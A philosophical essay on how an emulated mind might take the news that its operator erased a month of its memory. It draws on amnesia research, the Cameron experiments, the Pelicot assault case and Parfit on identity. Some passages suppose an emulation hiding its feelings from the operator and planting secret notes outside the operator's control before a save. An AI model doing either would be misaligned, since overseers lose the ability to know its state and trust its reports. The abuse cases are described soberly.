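People can reason about events they can't picture. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, gave six patients and ten healthy people a story about a man called Noel who is in a plane crash with his pilot friend. They asked which of the day's events Noel would later wish had gone differently. The patients named 5.0 on average and the healthy people 5.3. Every participant could also tell a coherent alternative version of the day.

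However, the patients' mental images of these alternatives were fragmented. When they chose from a list of changes that could have altered the outcome, they picked an average of 1.5 that involved picturing a place and 3.0 that did not. The healthy people picked about the same number of each. Mullally and Maguire had to use a stranger's story because their patients could not recall enough of their own lives to imagine them going differently. A patient who learned of a missing month could probably still reason about what might have happened in it, but nobody tested that.

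Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) make a similar point about K.C. in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*. K.C. could neither relive a past event nor picture a future one, but he knew that the past can't be changed and that the future can. He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order on a timeline, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. Researchers often describe people with severe amnesia as "stuck in time", as Servais and colleagues did in 2026.

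K.C. also cared about the future. Researchers asked him to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one up to ten years later, and his choices were within the normal range for 18 healthy people. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest 1% on living for present pleasure. Craver and colleagues report similar results from D.A., H.C. and another patient, and point out that no study has documented an "amnesic" temperament.

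Craver and colleagues cite the trouble Hassabis's patients had imagining scenes, and their findings don't contradict his. They dispute the further claim that someone who can't picture tomorrow has no sense of tomorrow. K.C. could say what regret was, and that people who feel it are "mad at themselves", but when asked what he most regretted about his own life, he couldn't think of anything.

### Would a vivid imagination make the news worse?

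On the night of 31 March, the emulation might lie awake picturing itself in a meeting on 20 March, saying something unforgivable to a friend. Its heart might race even though it has no evidence that this happened. K.C. might know just as well that something bad could have happened but be unable to picture it. If dread comes largely from imagining such scenes, amnesia may spare some patients that feeling when an intact mind would have it, and their calm would not carry over to an emulation.

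This argument is plausible, but it assumes that dread requires a clear mental picture, which none of these experiments tested. Hassabis's patients felt present in the scenes they imagined even though the scenes were fragmentary, so a fragmentary scene might be enough to cause dread. Healthy people also dread things they don't picture clearly, such as the result of a medical test. K.C.'s lack of regret fits the argument, but his amygdala was also damaged, and he may have had little to regret.

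If Hassabis is right, a patient's calm may come partly from being unable to picture the lost time, but if Squire is right, it must have some other source. Either way, the restored emulation's hippocampus would work as it did on 1 March, so the emulation could imagine whatever it could then.

The emulation might still imagine March inaccurately. One theory that Mullally and Maguire discuss holds that people imagine new events by recombining details of old ones. If so, the emulation would imagine March using its memories of February and earlier. It would picture the old office and the colleagues it already knew, but not the friend it made on 5 March, whom it would not remember. If it imagined something frightening, that would mostly reflect what it already feared on 1 March.

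### Hearing the news three times

An emulation that learns about one rollback can expect another, but a patient with dense amnesia can't learn from repeated experience in the same way. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which some decks pay better than others in the long run, people with hippocampal damage don't develop a clear preference for the better decks, even after many turns. But they are not necessarily reckless. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues found no risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person with episodic amnesia (*No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*). An emulation could both weigh the future and learn from experience, provided the operator let it keep its memory of that experience.

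A second rollback might erase the emulation's memory of being told about the first. Suppose the operator restores the emulation on 31 March, 30 April and 30 May and tells it each time. If every restore uses the state from 1 March, the emulation hears the news for the first time on all three dates. What it remembers on 30 May depends on which states the operator saved.

| What the operator restores | Earlier disclosures the emulation remembers on 30 May | Days between the save and 30 May |
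|---|---|---|
| The 1 March state each time | None | 90 |
| The 1 March state once, then a state saved on 1 April | 31 March | 59 |
| The 1 March state once, then a new state saved the day after each disclosure | 31 March and 30 April | 29 |

If the emulation is restored to its 1 March state each time, the news also gets worse, because the emulation has to take in a gap of 30 days, then 60, then 90. It also never gets used to the news. Suppose an emulation that remembered earlier disclosures had four bad days after the first, two after the second and one after the third, or seven in all. One that heard the news fresh each time would have at least 12. GA grew somewhat used to his mother's death despite his amnesia, but this emulation could not adapt in that way.

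An emulation restored from a state saved after the first disclosure would remember that disclosure and anything it had learned by then. In the second row of the table, though, it would not remember the disclosure on 30 April, because the state was saved before that date. Even if it remembered earlier disclosures, it might not get used to rollbacks. It might hear of a third one and conclude that they would never stop. We can't tell from the clinical evidence which reaction is more likely, since no patient with an intact brain has repeatedly lost their memory and clearly remembered being told about it before.

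Repeated restores from one state also erase what the emulation has worked out. If it had come to think concealment 50% likely by the end of April, the next restore would return it to 10%. It could never combine the missing logs for March with the missing logs for April unless somebody told it about both. The operator, however, would remember every conversation. They could announce the rollback in ten different ways to ten restored copies of the same state, see which wording produced the fewest questions, and use that one from then on. OpenMind experiments on Emma in a similar way when it looks for the states in which she works best.

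### If the saved state already knew about rollbacks

An emulation saved on 1 March without knowing that rollbacks were possible would have to learn on 31 March both that an operator can return it to an earlier state and that one has done so. If it already knew about rollbacks, it would only have to learn that one had happened, and it might work that out from the date on a calendar before the operator told it.

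An emulation that knows it has just been saved can't be sure whether the operator has already restored it. If the operator will restore the 1 March state three times, four runs continue from that state, one going on into March and three starting on later dates. All four are in the same state of mind until they check the date. An emulation that knew about the plan and gave each run equal weight would think it had a 75% chance of having been rolled back. Philosophers disagree about whether equal weights are right, but an emulation that had considered a rollback at all should be less shocked when it learns the date.

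Knowing the operator's habits would also change what the emulation could infer from a rollback. If operators roll emulations back only after trouble, a rollback is evidence of trouble in March. OpenMind erases Emma's memory whether or not she behaves well, so she could infer little from an erasure about what she had done. Our emulation should base its 90% probability of a routine reset on knowledge like this. An emulation that had never heard of routine resets would have no good basis for that number, and might initially give concealment a much higher probability.

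Advance knowledge would also let the emulation plan. Before 1 March, it could choose a secret phrase and a place outside the operator's control to leave itself notes. A note from March containing the phrase would be good evidence that the emulation had written it. The emulation would have to choose the phrase and the hiding place before the save, because it would forget anything it arranged in March. The plan would also fail if the operator ran another copy of the saved state and persuaded that copy to reveal the phrase.

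But a saved state can preserve fear as well as preparation. If the emulation spent the evening of 1 March worrying about being rolled back, every restore would begin with that worry, and the news would confirm it. If it had come to terms with the possibility by then, it would keep that acceptance after every restore, even though each full restore would erase any adjustment it made later.

### Does competence make adjustment easier?

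An intact mind would probably cope with the news better than most amnesic patients. The emulation could ask whether it had hurt anybody in March, hear that it had not, check with two friends and stop wondering. It could also decide what to do about unfinished work, and talk about the loss with someone who had known it for years. People usually adjust to bad news this way, and doing so depends on remembering earlier conversations.

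Studies of transient global amnesia offer some support, since the recovered patients whom Noël and colleagues tested after four months had nearly normal anxiety and mood. But those patients had no reason to suspect that anyone was hiding something from them, and little to imagine about the time they had lost, whereas an emulation missing 30 days might have no witness except the operator.

So whether competence helps probably depends on what the emulation can find out. If the logs are complete and trustworthy, it might establish within a day that March was dull, and its imagined scenes would lose most of their force. If the logs are missing, it could stay at 25% for years, because unlike a patient who forgets the suspicion overnight, it would remember it each morning and might never find anything to resolve it.

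The logs might also show that something terrible did happen. The emulation would then learn about it clearly and remember it, and could imagine the parts the logs left out. A patient with dense amnesia who heard the same account would be upset and then forget the facts, perhaps before the distress faded. Unlike the patient, the emulation could start to recover from what it had learned, unless the operator restored the 1 March state again.

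## What changes when someone caused the erasure and the emulation knows who?

Hardly any of the amnesia described so far resulted from someone's decision. A virus attacked Clive Wearing's brain, and K.C. crashed a motorcycle. H.M. is a partial exception because surgery caused his amnesia, but his surgeon, Scoville, was trying to stop seizures and did not expect the operation to damage his memory. On 31 March the emulation would learn that its operator had chosen to erase a month of its life. Few people with intact brains have ever received such news, so the evidence has to come from experiments on whether a harm feels worse when it is intentional, surveys of trauma after assaults and accidents, and two cases in which one person took away another's memory.

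### Does it hurt more when somebody means it?

In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) gave 48 volunteers electric shocks and varied what they believed about the person responsible. The volunteers thought they were working with a partner in the next room, who was really helping the researchers. On each trial, a computer showed two tasks and the partner supposedly chose one for the volunteer to do. In some trials the choice was between judging the pitch of tones and rating the discomfort of a shock to the wrist.

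The partner chose the shocks for one group and the tones for the other, but the researchers had told the volunteers in the second group that the computer was secretly swapping the partner's choices, so choosing tones produced a shock. All the volunteers saw the partner's choice and the coming task in advance, so no shock was a surprise. The researchers had set the voltage for each person at a level that person found very uncomfortable.

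The researchers excluded five volunteers, four of whom had become suspicious, leaving 43. Those who believed the shocks were intentional rated them 3.62 on a seven-point scale, while the others rated them 3.00. The two groups had given similar ratings in practice rounds, before the partner had any say. Ratings also fell from round to round, as usually happens with repeated pain, but only among people who thought the shocks were unintentional.

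The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but with only 43 people the statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.03). Results like this often shrink in larger replications, so I would treat the direction as plausible and the size as unknown.

The volunteers in the unintentional group also knew that their partner had tried to spare them, so the experiment compared a partner who chose to hurt them with one who tried not to. It had no condition in which the shocks were nobody's doing. Malice may have made the shocks feel worse, or kindness may have made them easier to bear. Gray argued in a later paper, *The Power of Good Intentions*, that pain is milder when people think the person causing it means well.

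An operator's motives may not fit either of Gray and Wegner's groups. They describe intentional harms as having the specific purpose of causing pain, but an operator who erases March so that the emulation will be rested wants the erasure, not the distress. Still, the partner who chose the shocks knew they would hurt and could have chosen the tones. An operator who knows the emulation will mind, and could let it keep running instead, is in much the same position. One who believes the emulation won't mind is closer to a well-meaning partner with bad information.

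People usually get used to repeated discomfort, but in this experiment they did so only when they thought the partner had not meant to hurt them. If the result holds up, an emulation that remembered earlier disclosures might feel roughly as bad the third time it heard that its operator had deliberately erased a month as it did the first time. However, three rounds of shocks in one laboratory session are very different from losing three months of memory.

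### Is trauma worse after an assault than after an accident?

Laboratory shocks are a minor harm. *A Systematic Review of PTSD Prevalence and Trajectories* (Santiago, Ursano and colleagues, 2013) covers much more serious ones. It includes studies that measured post-traumatic stress disorder at least twice in the year after a traumatic event, in people who had not been treated for it. The studies covered 35 groups of survivors, 14 of intentional events such as assault, terrorism or war, and 21 of unintentional ones such as earthquakes and car crashes. The table gives the percentage with PTSD.

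| Months after the event | Intentional: median | Intentional: mean | Unintentional: median | Unintentional: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 12.9 | 14.4 |
| 12 | 23.3 | 23.1 | 14.0 | 14.8 |

After unintentional events, both the median and the mean rate of PTSD fell over the year. After intentional events, the median doubled but the mean ended almost exactly where it started. Santiago and colleagues prefer medians because the rates are very skewed (at one month, those after intentional events ranged from 3.1% to 87.5%). But a group only had to be measured twice to be included, so the one-month and 12-month figures don't come from exactly the same groups, which may account for some of the rise in the median.

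We can check this against the five studies that followed individuals after intentional events. Santiago and colleagues report, again using medians, that only 3.5% of PTSD cases in these studies began after the first assessment. A rate that low would make it hard to explain why the overall rate doubled. Adding up the people across the studies instead gives 39 late cases out of 113, or about 35%, but 26 of the 39 come from a single study of soldiers injured in battle. These studies show that PTSD can appear late after deliberate harm, but they don't establish that it usually does.

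Later reviews are mixed. *Posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) prevalence* (Schincariol, Orrù and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of earlier meta-analyses and found PTSD in 25.4% of people after intentional events and 22.5% after unintentional ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). In *Work-related posttraumatic stress disorder in paramedics*, PTSD was slightly less common after human-made disasters (12.0%) than after natural ones (15.6%), but the margins of error overlap, and a human-made disaster can be an accident.

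The strongest evidence for an effect comes from very young children. *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Trauma-Exposed Preschool-Aged Children* reports PTSD in 32.6% of children after trauma caused by another person, against 10.7% after other trauma. But it also reports 35.3% after repeated trauma and 11.3% after a single event. Adults who hurt small children often do so more than once, while a child is rarely in several car crashes, so the two comparisons may largely measure the same thing.

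The fall in PTSD after unintentional events looks better supported. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder*, which covers 82 studies of road accident survivors, the rate fell from 29.4% at one month to 18.8% at three months.

People who suffer assaults differ from people who suffer earthquakes in more than the cause of their trauma. They may be poorer, have experienced more trauma before, or go home to the person who attacked them. Santiago and colleagues cite a comparison in which 26% of survivors had PTSD after intentional disasters, 16% after natural disasters and 10% after technological disasters. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances before the disaster and the make-up of each sample.

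I conclude that the intent behind an event has at most a modest effect on how many people develop PTSD. Intent may have other effects that these studies didn't measure, since a person can be furious for years, or stop trusting anyone in a uniform, without meeting the criteria for PTSD. The restored emulation would not remember being in danger, so we can learn little about it directly from the percentages. But it would still know that somebody had meant to erase its memories, so any distress that comes from that kind of knowledge would carry over.

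### Three reasons to be upset

Suppose the emulation is upset on 1 April. It might be upset that a month is missing, or about something that happened during the month, such as a threat or a humiliation it has since read about. Or it might be upset that the operator treats its memory as something to remove when convenient.

An emulation can regret losing the month, object to the decision to erase it, or resent the operator's power to do so, and it can have one of these reactions without the others. If a hardware fault had destroyed the month, the emulation would still have the gap but nobody to resent for it. If trustworthy logs showed that the month had been dull, the emulation would have no reason to regret losing it but could still object to the decision. An emulation that had never been rolled back might also resent the operator's power to do it. People react this way to other intrusions.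 A tenant who discovers that her landlord has been letting himself in while she sleeps may be badly shaken, even if he took nothing and she never woke.

If nobody caused a patient's amnesia, the patient can have only the first two reasons. To learn about the third, we need to study people whose memories someone removed, and their cases are much messier than the tenant's.

### Ewen Cameron's patients

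The psychiatrist Ewen Cameron directed the Allan Memorial Institute, the psychiatric wing of the Royal Victoria Hospital in Montreal. From 1948 to 1964, he and his staff gave patients a treatment he called depatterning. He thought he could break down the disordered patterns in a patient's mind and build healthier ones in their place. To break down the old patterns, he used long periods of drug-induced sleep and electroshock treatment far more intensive than psychiatrists normally gave. To build new ones, he played patients recorded messages, sometimes thousands of times. The Canadian government helped pay for the work, as did the CIA through MK-ULTRA, its secret Cold War research programme on mind control.

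Depatterning resembles the crudest kind of partial restore. Cameron had no saved state to return patients to and no way to choose which memories they lost. The Quebec Superior Court's *Judgment Dismissing Steel Action* (2025) summarises a lawsuit in which relatives of former patients allege that the treatment returned patients to an infantile state with "substantial or total loss of memory" and left some of them passive, paranoid or unable to act. The judge took these allegations as true for the purpose of his ruling and did not test them. In 1967, A. E. Schwartzman and P. E. Termansen published a follow-up of patients who had undergone intensive electroshock at the institute. More than half of those who answered their questionnaire reported lasting amnesia for a period of six months to ten years before treatment.

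Most patients could not have known that they were part of an experiment, and the CIA's role became public only in the 1970s. According to the BBC's *At 16, I was experimented on by the CIA*, a judge sent Lana Ponting to the institute for a month in April 1958, when she was 16, for "disobedient" behaviour. Hürriyet's Turkish retelling of the interview, *Bu kapıdan içeri girdiğinde çocuk denecek yaştaydı*, adds that she had no idea she was a research subject. Decades later she obtained her medical file through an access-to-information request. It indicates that staff gave her LSD, barbiturates, a stimulant and nitrous oxide. In one note, Cameron records that she became violent and screamed under the nitrous oxide.

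Ponting remembers the institute's medicinal smell and a recording she heard hundreds of times. In it, a voice told her that she was a good girl and then that she was a bad girl. So her case is much more about discovering what somebody had done to her than about a missing month.

Former patients and their families have spent decades seeking compensation. In 1988 the CIA settled a suit by a small group of them for $750,000. In 1992 the Canadian government paid 77 people C$100,000 each without admitting liability. Two former patients, Morrow and Kastner, sued the hospital unsuccessfully in the Quebec courts.

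In October 2025 the Superior Court dismissed a suit brought by Alison Steel, whose mother had been a patient, and 50 other relatives. They had asked for C$850,000 per family. In Quebec, people have three years to sue from when they know enough about the fault, the injury and the link between the two. Steel sued in 2019 and argued that, until a 2017 news article, the families had believed the earlier defeats barred them from suing. The judge expressed sympathy but held that a mistake about the law doesn't suspend the three-year limit. He did not need to decide the federal government's other argument, that Steel had already signed a settlement with it in 2017.

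A separate class action is continuing. In July 2025 the Superior Court authorised Ponting and Julie Tanny to sue the hospital, McGill University and the federal government. Patients, their immediate families and their estates can take part, according to Éducaloi's *A Class Action for Victims of the MKULTRA Program*. The hospital sought permission to appeal, but the Quebec Court of Appeal refused it on 13 November (*Judgment Rejecting Permission to Appeal*, 2025). The class action can now move towards trial, but Canadian Lawyer reports that no court has ordered compensation in it. The plaintiffs can't seek punitive damages, because the events came before Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms took effect, according to Academica's *Quebec Superior Court judge authorizes class-action lawsuit against Canada, McGill, Royal Vic*. They can't sue the United States either, because the Quebec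 courts found that it had immunity. Canada's highest court declined to review the matter, according to CTV News' *Supreme Court won't hear appeal in Montreal brainwashing experiments case*.

Cameron's name is on the files, but people have argued for half a century about who is to blame. In its request to appeal, the hospital maintained that earlier rulings had already established that Cameron's treatments met the medical standards of his day and that the hospital was not responsible for his actions. The class action alleges that the hospital and the university ran or allowed a system of abusive experiments, which the government helped to fund. An emulation might similarly know that a technician named Paul pressed the button on 31 March, but be unable to find out whether he was following company policy, a client's request or a regulator's order. It might then suspect that its anger at Paul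 is misplaced.

As evidence on memory loss, Cameron's patients have the same weakness as H.M. Most were ill before treatment, and repeated electroshock and heavy sedation may have harmed their brains as well as their memories. The hospital made a similar point, arguing that each patient's earlier condition and the effects of treatment need individual proof. Many of the people now describing the harm are patients' children, who watched a parent change. Their accounts may be accurate, but a daughter's grief at losing her mother's attention is little evidence of how the mother felt about the gap in her memory.

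Schwartzman and Termansen thought the anxiety patients felt over memory trouble, "real or imagined", was a reason not to use the treatment. If patients can be anxious about an imagined gap, then believing that something is missing can be enough to cause distress, and a restored emulation would have good reason to believe it. However, these patients had also been through the treatment, so we can't tell how much of their anxiety came from the belief alone.

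### Gisèle Pelicot

For almost ten years, until 2020, Dominique Pelicot secretly sedated his wife, Gisèle, and he and men he had contacted online raped her while she was unconscious. She knew nothing about it, but she noticed that she was losing hours and sometimes whole days, and she and her children feared that she had Alzheimer's disease or a brain tumour. She consulted doctors, who found no explanation, and her husband went with her to appointments.

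In September 2020 a security guard caught him filming women in a supermarket without their knowledge. Police searched his devices and found recordings he had kept of the assaults. On 2 November officers told his wife and showed her some of the images. In December 2024 a court in Avignon convicted him and 50 other men. She had given up her right to anonymity so that the trial could be public, and she told the court that her façade was solid but inside she was "a field of ruins".

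Pelicot's case is in one respect better evidence than any patient's, because she lived with memory gaps for years before she learned their cause, while most amnesic people learn of both at about the same time. During those years she was frightened because she thought she was ill. The news on 2 November didn't lengthen the gaps, and it ruled out an unexplained brain disease, yet it devastated her. So the missing hours themselves were not the main cause of what she felt afterwards.

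But she learned in a single conversation that men had raped her, that her husband had arranged it and that he had been drugging her so that she would not know. We can't say how much of her distress came from the assaults, how much from the removal of her memory and how much from the end of a marriage of nearly 50 years. It would also be strange to ask her to separate the assaults from the memory removal, since he took away her memory in order to commit them. Similarly, if an operator mistreated an emulation in March and then erased its memory of March to hide it, the erasure would be part of the mistreatment.

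Survivors of drug-facilitated assault can know they were assaulted without remembering it. Gauntlett-Gilbert, Keegan and Petrak (2004) wrote one of the first papers on treating PTSD in these patients, who often remember little or nothing of the assault. In standard PTSD treatments, the patient goes over the memory in detail until it becomes less distressing. Someone who was unconscious has no such memory. She may have a few fragments, such as a voice or a ceiling, along with what she has imagined and what others have told her. A therapist can still work on her beliefs about the event (for instance, that she ought to have noticed) and on the scenes she imagines.

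An emulation would not have the physical injuries, and a full restore would leave no memory fragments or learned fear, both of which could survive sedation in a human brain. But most of what hurt Pelicot on 2 November was what she learned from police officers and photographs, and she understood it fully. A restored emulation could learn something equally terrible and understand it just as well. If the events were comparable, I see no reason to expect it to take the news better.

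The emulation's position is stranger than Pelicot's because it would have been awake throughout March. The drugs kept Pelicot from forming memories, so she didn't know what was happening at the time. The emulation might have known about the mistreatment, complained about it and begged the operator not to roll it back, and on 31 March it would have to learn about that too.

### Can any case isolate the removal itself?

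The table sets these cases beside a patient who has recovered from an attack of transient global amnesia.

| Case | Missing time | Distressing events in that time | Someone removed the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered transient global amnesia | Hours | Usually few | No |
| Cameron's patients | Months or years, with possible brain damage | Yes | Yes, supposedly as treatment |
| Pelicot before 2 November 2020 | Hours or days, repeatedly | Yes, but unknown to her | Yes, but unknown to her |
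| Pelicot afterwards | The same | Yes, and known | Yes, and known |

Transient global amnesia comes closest to showing the effect of a memory gap alone, and the two Pelicot rows show how much worse knowing what happened can make it. No case shows the effect of the removal alone, because people who erase others' memories without permission usually do something else to them as well.

Emulations could in principle fill that row. A researcher could start three copies from one saved state on 1 March, let each live through the same dull month, and then restore all three to that state. She could tell one copy that a fault had destroyed the month, tell another that the operator had erased it on purpose, and tell the third nothing for a week. Since the first two would have lost the same month, any difference between them would come from believing that someone chose to erase it. But at least one copy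 would be lied to and all three would lose a month, which would be hard to justify in a study of whether such treatment is harmful.

The experiment with shocks is the closest evidence so far on the effect of removal alone. It suggests that people mind a harm more when somebody chose it, but the harm in the experiment was a brief pain that the volunteers had agreed to risk.

### What if the emulation agreed to it?

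Medical sedation is good evidence that a memory gap is not enough to upset someone, even when another person caused it. Many people are given a sedative such as midazolam before an uncomfortable procedure and remember little or nothing of it afterwards. They agreed beforehand, they know roughly when the gap began and what the staff were doing, and most seem glad to have missed it.

An emulation might have similar reasons to agree. It could want to spend March testing unpleasant simulations without remembering them afterwards, or to read a friend's confidential manuscript without being able to leak it later. It might even ask for a rollback after a month it would rather not have had. Given the result on good intentions, we would expect less distress if an operator rolled the emulation back for its own benefit rather than to save money.

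But consent works differently when the erased period includes the moment of consent. Suppose the emulation has a dreadful March and, on 28 March, asks to be returned to its 1 March state. The restored emulation won't remember asking. The operator will tell it that it requested the erasure, but an operator who had erased the month for other reasons would say the same. A sedated patient doesn't have this problem, because the drug usually leaves her memory of signing the consent form intact.

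The reverse case seems to me more troubling. Suppose that on 1 March the emulation agrees that the operator may roll it back at the end of the month, and its state is then saved. On 20 March, having made a close friend, it changes its mind and tells the operator, who rolls it back on 31 March anyway. The restored emulation remembers giving permission but not withdrawing it. It may be calm, and if anyone asks, it will say that it agreed. A patient who told her doctor to stop could complain later if she remembered saying it, but here the operator has erased the emulation's memory of refusing.

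If an emulation remembers consenting, its calm is weak evidence that the erasure was acceptable. We would need to know what it was saying on 30 March. A record kept outside the operator's control could show this, or the emulation could leave itself a note containing the secret phrase it chose before the save.

An operator who wanted to be safe would ask the emulation again on the last day, because it is unclear whether permission given on 1 March still holds after the emulation withdraws it on 20 March. Some people will say that it does, because permission is binding in the way a promise is. People do sometimes bind themselves like this, for example by asking a friend to take their car keys before a party, but the friend keeps the keys only until morning. A better comparison might be a patient who agrees to an operation and then says no on the way into the theatre, and surgeons are expected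 to listen to her. Neither comparison settles the matter when a month of someone's life is at stake.

### When the operator is the only witness

After an attack of transient global amnesia, a spouse can usually tell the patient what happened during the missing hours, but the emulation may have to ask the operator, who caused the gap and may not want to discuss it.

For nearly a decade Pelicot was in something like this position without knowing it. The man who went with her to doctors about her memory lapses was causing them, and while he said nothing, she looked for the cause in her own body. An emulation that found discrepancies in its calendar and had never heard of rollbacks might also conclude that it was malfunctioning. Once Pelicot knew the truth, she had reason to doubt everything he had told her over those years. An operator who hides a rollback and then admits to it should expect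 the emulation to doubt it too, even when it later tells the truth.

Even an honest operator that discloses the rollback at once is hard to believe. If it says "Nothing much happened in March," the emulation learns almost nothing, because an operator with something to hide would say the same thing. A detailed account is more useful than a general reassurance because the emulation can check the details against other people's memories, and an invented account would contain more claims that could prove false.

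The source of a record matters as much as its contents. Most of what Ponting knows about the drugs staff gave her comes from a file kept by the institution that experimented on her. Pelicot learned about the assaults from recordings made by the man who organised them. Both records came from the wrongdoers, but they are credible because they count against the people who made them, who did not choose to hand them over. Similarly, a log that police seized from an emulation's operator would deserve more trust than an identical log the operator had offered, especially if the contents embarrassed the operator.

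Asking may also be risky for the emulation, because the operator has just shown that it can erase the emulation's suspicions. If the emulation presses too hard on 1 April, the operator might decide to erase the conversation and try again, hoping it goes more smoothly. The company that owns Emma in Bradley and Saad's scenario would have few scruples about doing this. A prudent emulation might therefore thank the operator for its honesty and keep its doubts to itself.

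Emulations may hide their feelings from an operator that can roll them back, so the operator is a poor judge of how they feel. If a company reported that 95% of its emulations took the news of a rollback calmly, we would not know how many were calm and how many were afraid. Hospital patients can also be reluctant to criticise a nurse they will need again that evening, but the problem is milder there because the nurse can't make them forget the complaint. To find out what the emulations thought, someone independent would have to ask them and convince them that the operator could not listen in or roll them back for what they said.

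An emulation might also trust its operator more because it depends on that operator. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd's betrayal trauma theory holds that people abused by someone they rely on may fail to see the betrayal, because seeing it would endanger a relationship they can't do without. The theory grew out of work on children abused by their carers, and researchers still dispute how well the evidence supports it. If Freyd is right, an emulation might accept a weak explanation and feel content with it because it has no other operator to go to.

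These predictions conflict, and we have no general way to choose between them. An emulation that had friends outside the company, its own money and the right to move to another operator could risk being suspicious and saying so. One that had none of these might be trusting, or it might be frightened and not say so, and the two could sound the same in conversation.

Much of the problem would go away if the operator were not the only witness. Suppose an outside body held a sealed copy of the March logs, the emulation could read them after a rollback, and it had known about this arrangement before the save. The emulation could then check within a day whether the operator's account was true. It might still resent the decision to erase the month, but it would not have to rely on the person it resented to learn what had happened.

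## Is the erased period part of the restored emulation's own past?

The restored emulation could learn what happened in March from trustworthy logs, but it would still have to decide whether it was reading about itself. Patients with amnesia rarely have this problem, because they lived through the hours they lost. For example, a man with transient global amnesia spends an afternoon repeating the same question, and his brain the next morning has developed from the brain that was asking it.

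The restored emulation and the emulation that lived through March both developed from the state of 1 March. The March run continued from that state until the operator stopped it, and the restored emulation then continued from the same state, so it did not develop from the March run. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines people who reproduce by dividing and who remember the lives of those they divided from. The first, Eve, is psychologically continuous with all her descendants, meaning that overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect her to them. But descendants on different branches are not continuous with each other. In our example, the emulation of 1 March corresponds to Eve, and the March run and the restored emulation are on different branches.

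This much follows from the definition of a full restore, but what it means for the emulation is disputed. On the gap view, March is part of the emulation's own past that it has forgotten. On the branch view, March belongs to a separate branch of the person, which ended on 31 March. On the degree view, March may be partly the emulation's own, depending on how much changed during the month.

### A gap in one life

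Parfit sometimes took sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour and then erased his memory of the second half of it. He says that during that half hour he was on a psychological branch-line, because he would wake with no memory of what he had thought or felt. If he solved a practical problem then, he had to write himself a letter and leave it where he would notice it, because he would not remember his decision. He once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

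In the morning, Parfit's memories carried on from the middle of the hour, much as the restored emulation's would carry on from 1 March. Yet he had no doubt that he had written the letter. Speaks (2018) adds, in the lecture notes *Personal identity and division*, that the idea of taking such a pill does not terrify us, though we might think it slightly better to remember the half hour. If March is a longer version of that half hour, the emulation has forgotten part of its own life.

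The comparison is weaker than it looks because the pill affected only Parfit's memory. He woke with the same brain that had been awake during the forgotten half hour, along with any mood that half hour had produced. Parfit would not think this important. He compares caring about having the same brain to wanting to keep one's original wedding ring when an exact copy is available, which is reasonable as a mild preference. But he also discusses Thomas Nagel's view that a person essentially is their brain. Someone who agrees with Nagel can say that the pill-taker survives because his brain does, and would then have to identify what corresponds to the brain for an emulation. The computer is an obvious candidate, but the operator might move the program to a different machine every night.

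On the gap view, we would expect the emulation to be annoyed at losing time. It would have to redo its work and apologise to people it had forgotten, and it might be ashamed of what it said to its colleague on 12 March.

### A branch that ended

Suppose the operator starts a second copy from the 1 March state on 2 March, while the first emulation is still running. The two could talk to each other, as Parfit and his replica do over an intercom in his Branch-Line Case. A scanner on Earth records Parfit's body so that a machine on Mars can build an exact replica, but the scanner damages his heart, and he will die within days. When he pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, so it seems clear to him that "he is one person, and I am another". It is natural to think that his prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death.

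If the operator stopped the first emulation on 31 March, the second would have lost nothing, though someone very like it would have ended. In the original example, the operator does almost the same thing but starts the second emulation only after stopping the first. If the delay makes no difference, March is part of someone else's past in that example too, not the restored emulation's.

Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious, humanlike AI who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored a week later from a backup made five months earlier. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. If the police accused her of a crime committed in July, she could argue that someone could have installed the March backup in a second body straight away. By her argument, that second Shriya would not be guilty of what the first did in July, and her own case differs only in that the backup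 was installed later.

Parfit's pill suggests the opposite conclusion. He says the pill case is just like a version of the Branch-Line Case in which the machine builds the replica only after the original has died. So this delayed copy resembles both the man who took the pill, who has plainly forgotten half an hour of his own evening, and a replica who is plainly somebody else. Shriya argues from the replica to the delayed copy, but one could equally argue from the pill case, and the delay alone gives no reason to trust one comparison over the other.

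Parfit thinks we don't need to choose. Once we know that the original will die and that the replica will remember his life up to the scan, there is no further fact about whether the replica is "really" him. Speaks supports this with an example in which surgeons can save you only by transplanting the halves of your brain into new bodies, and each transplant has a 60% chance of working. If two successes would mean that you had not survived, you should ask for only one transplant, because the chance that exactly one of two works is only 48%. Almost everyone would ask for both, which gives an 84% chance that at least one works. So people don't seem to treat having a second continuation as a kind of death.

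This makes it easier to accept the restored emulation as a good continuation of the emulation of 1 March. It is less comforting about the March run, because no continuation after 31 March remembered that month. In Parfit (1987), the replica reassures the dying man by promising to look after his children and write the book he had planned. An operator could offer similar reassurance on 30 March, but the emulation might reply that its successor won't know about the friend it made on 5 March and so can't look after her.

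Parfit admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. The dying man has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward along the replica's life, which Parfit calls a difficult psychological manoeuvre. An emulation that knew on 30 March that it would be rolled back the next day would have to do the same.

On the branch view, the restored emulation has not lost any time, because its own life is ahead of it. But someone who shared all its memories until a month ago is gone. The restored emulation might feel grief, and perhaps guilt at running in the other's place, or it might feel very little, since it never met the emulation that ended.

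### A matter of degree

Schwitzgebel compares Shriya's return after five months to a video-game character going back to a save point. She has to retake her knitting course, and her partner Alaleh tells her what she missed. If her last backup were ten years old, she would return as a 25-year-old instead of a 35-year-old. If it dated from when she was five, the restored child would probably grow into a very different person, and he thinks this would be much more like death. He concludes that death may be a matter of degree.

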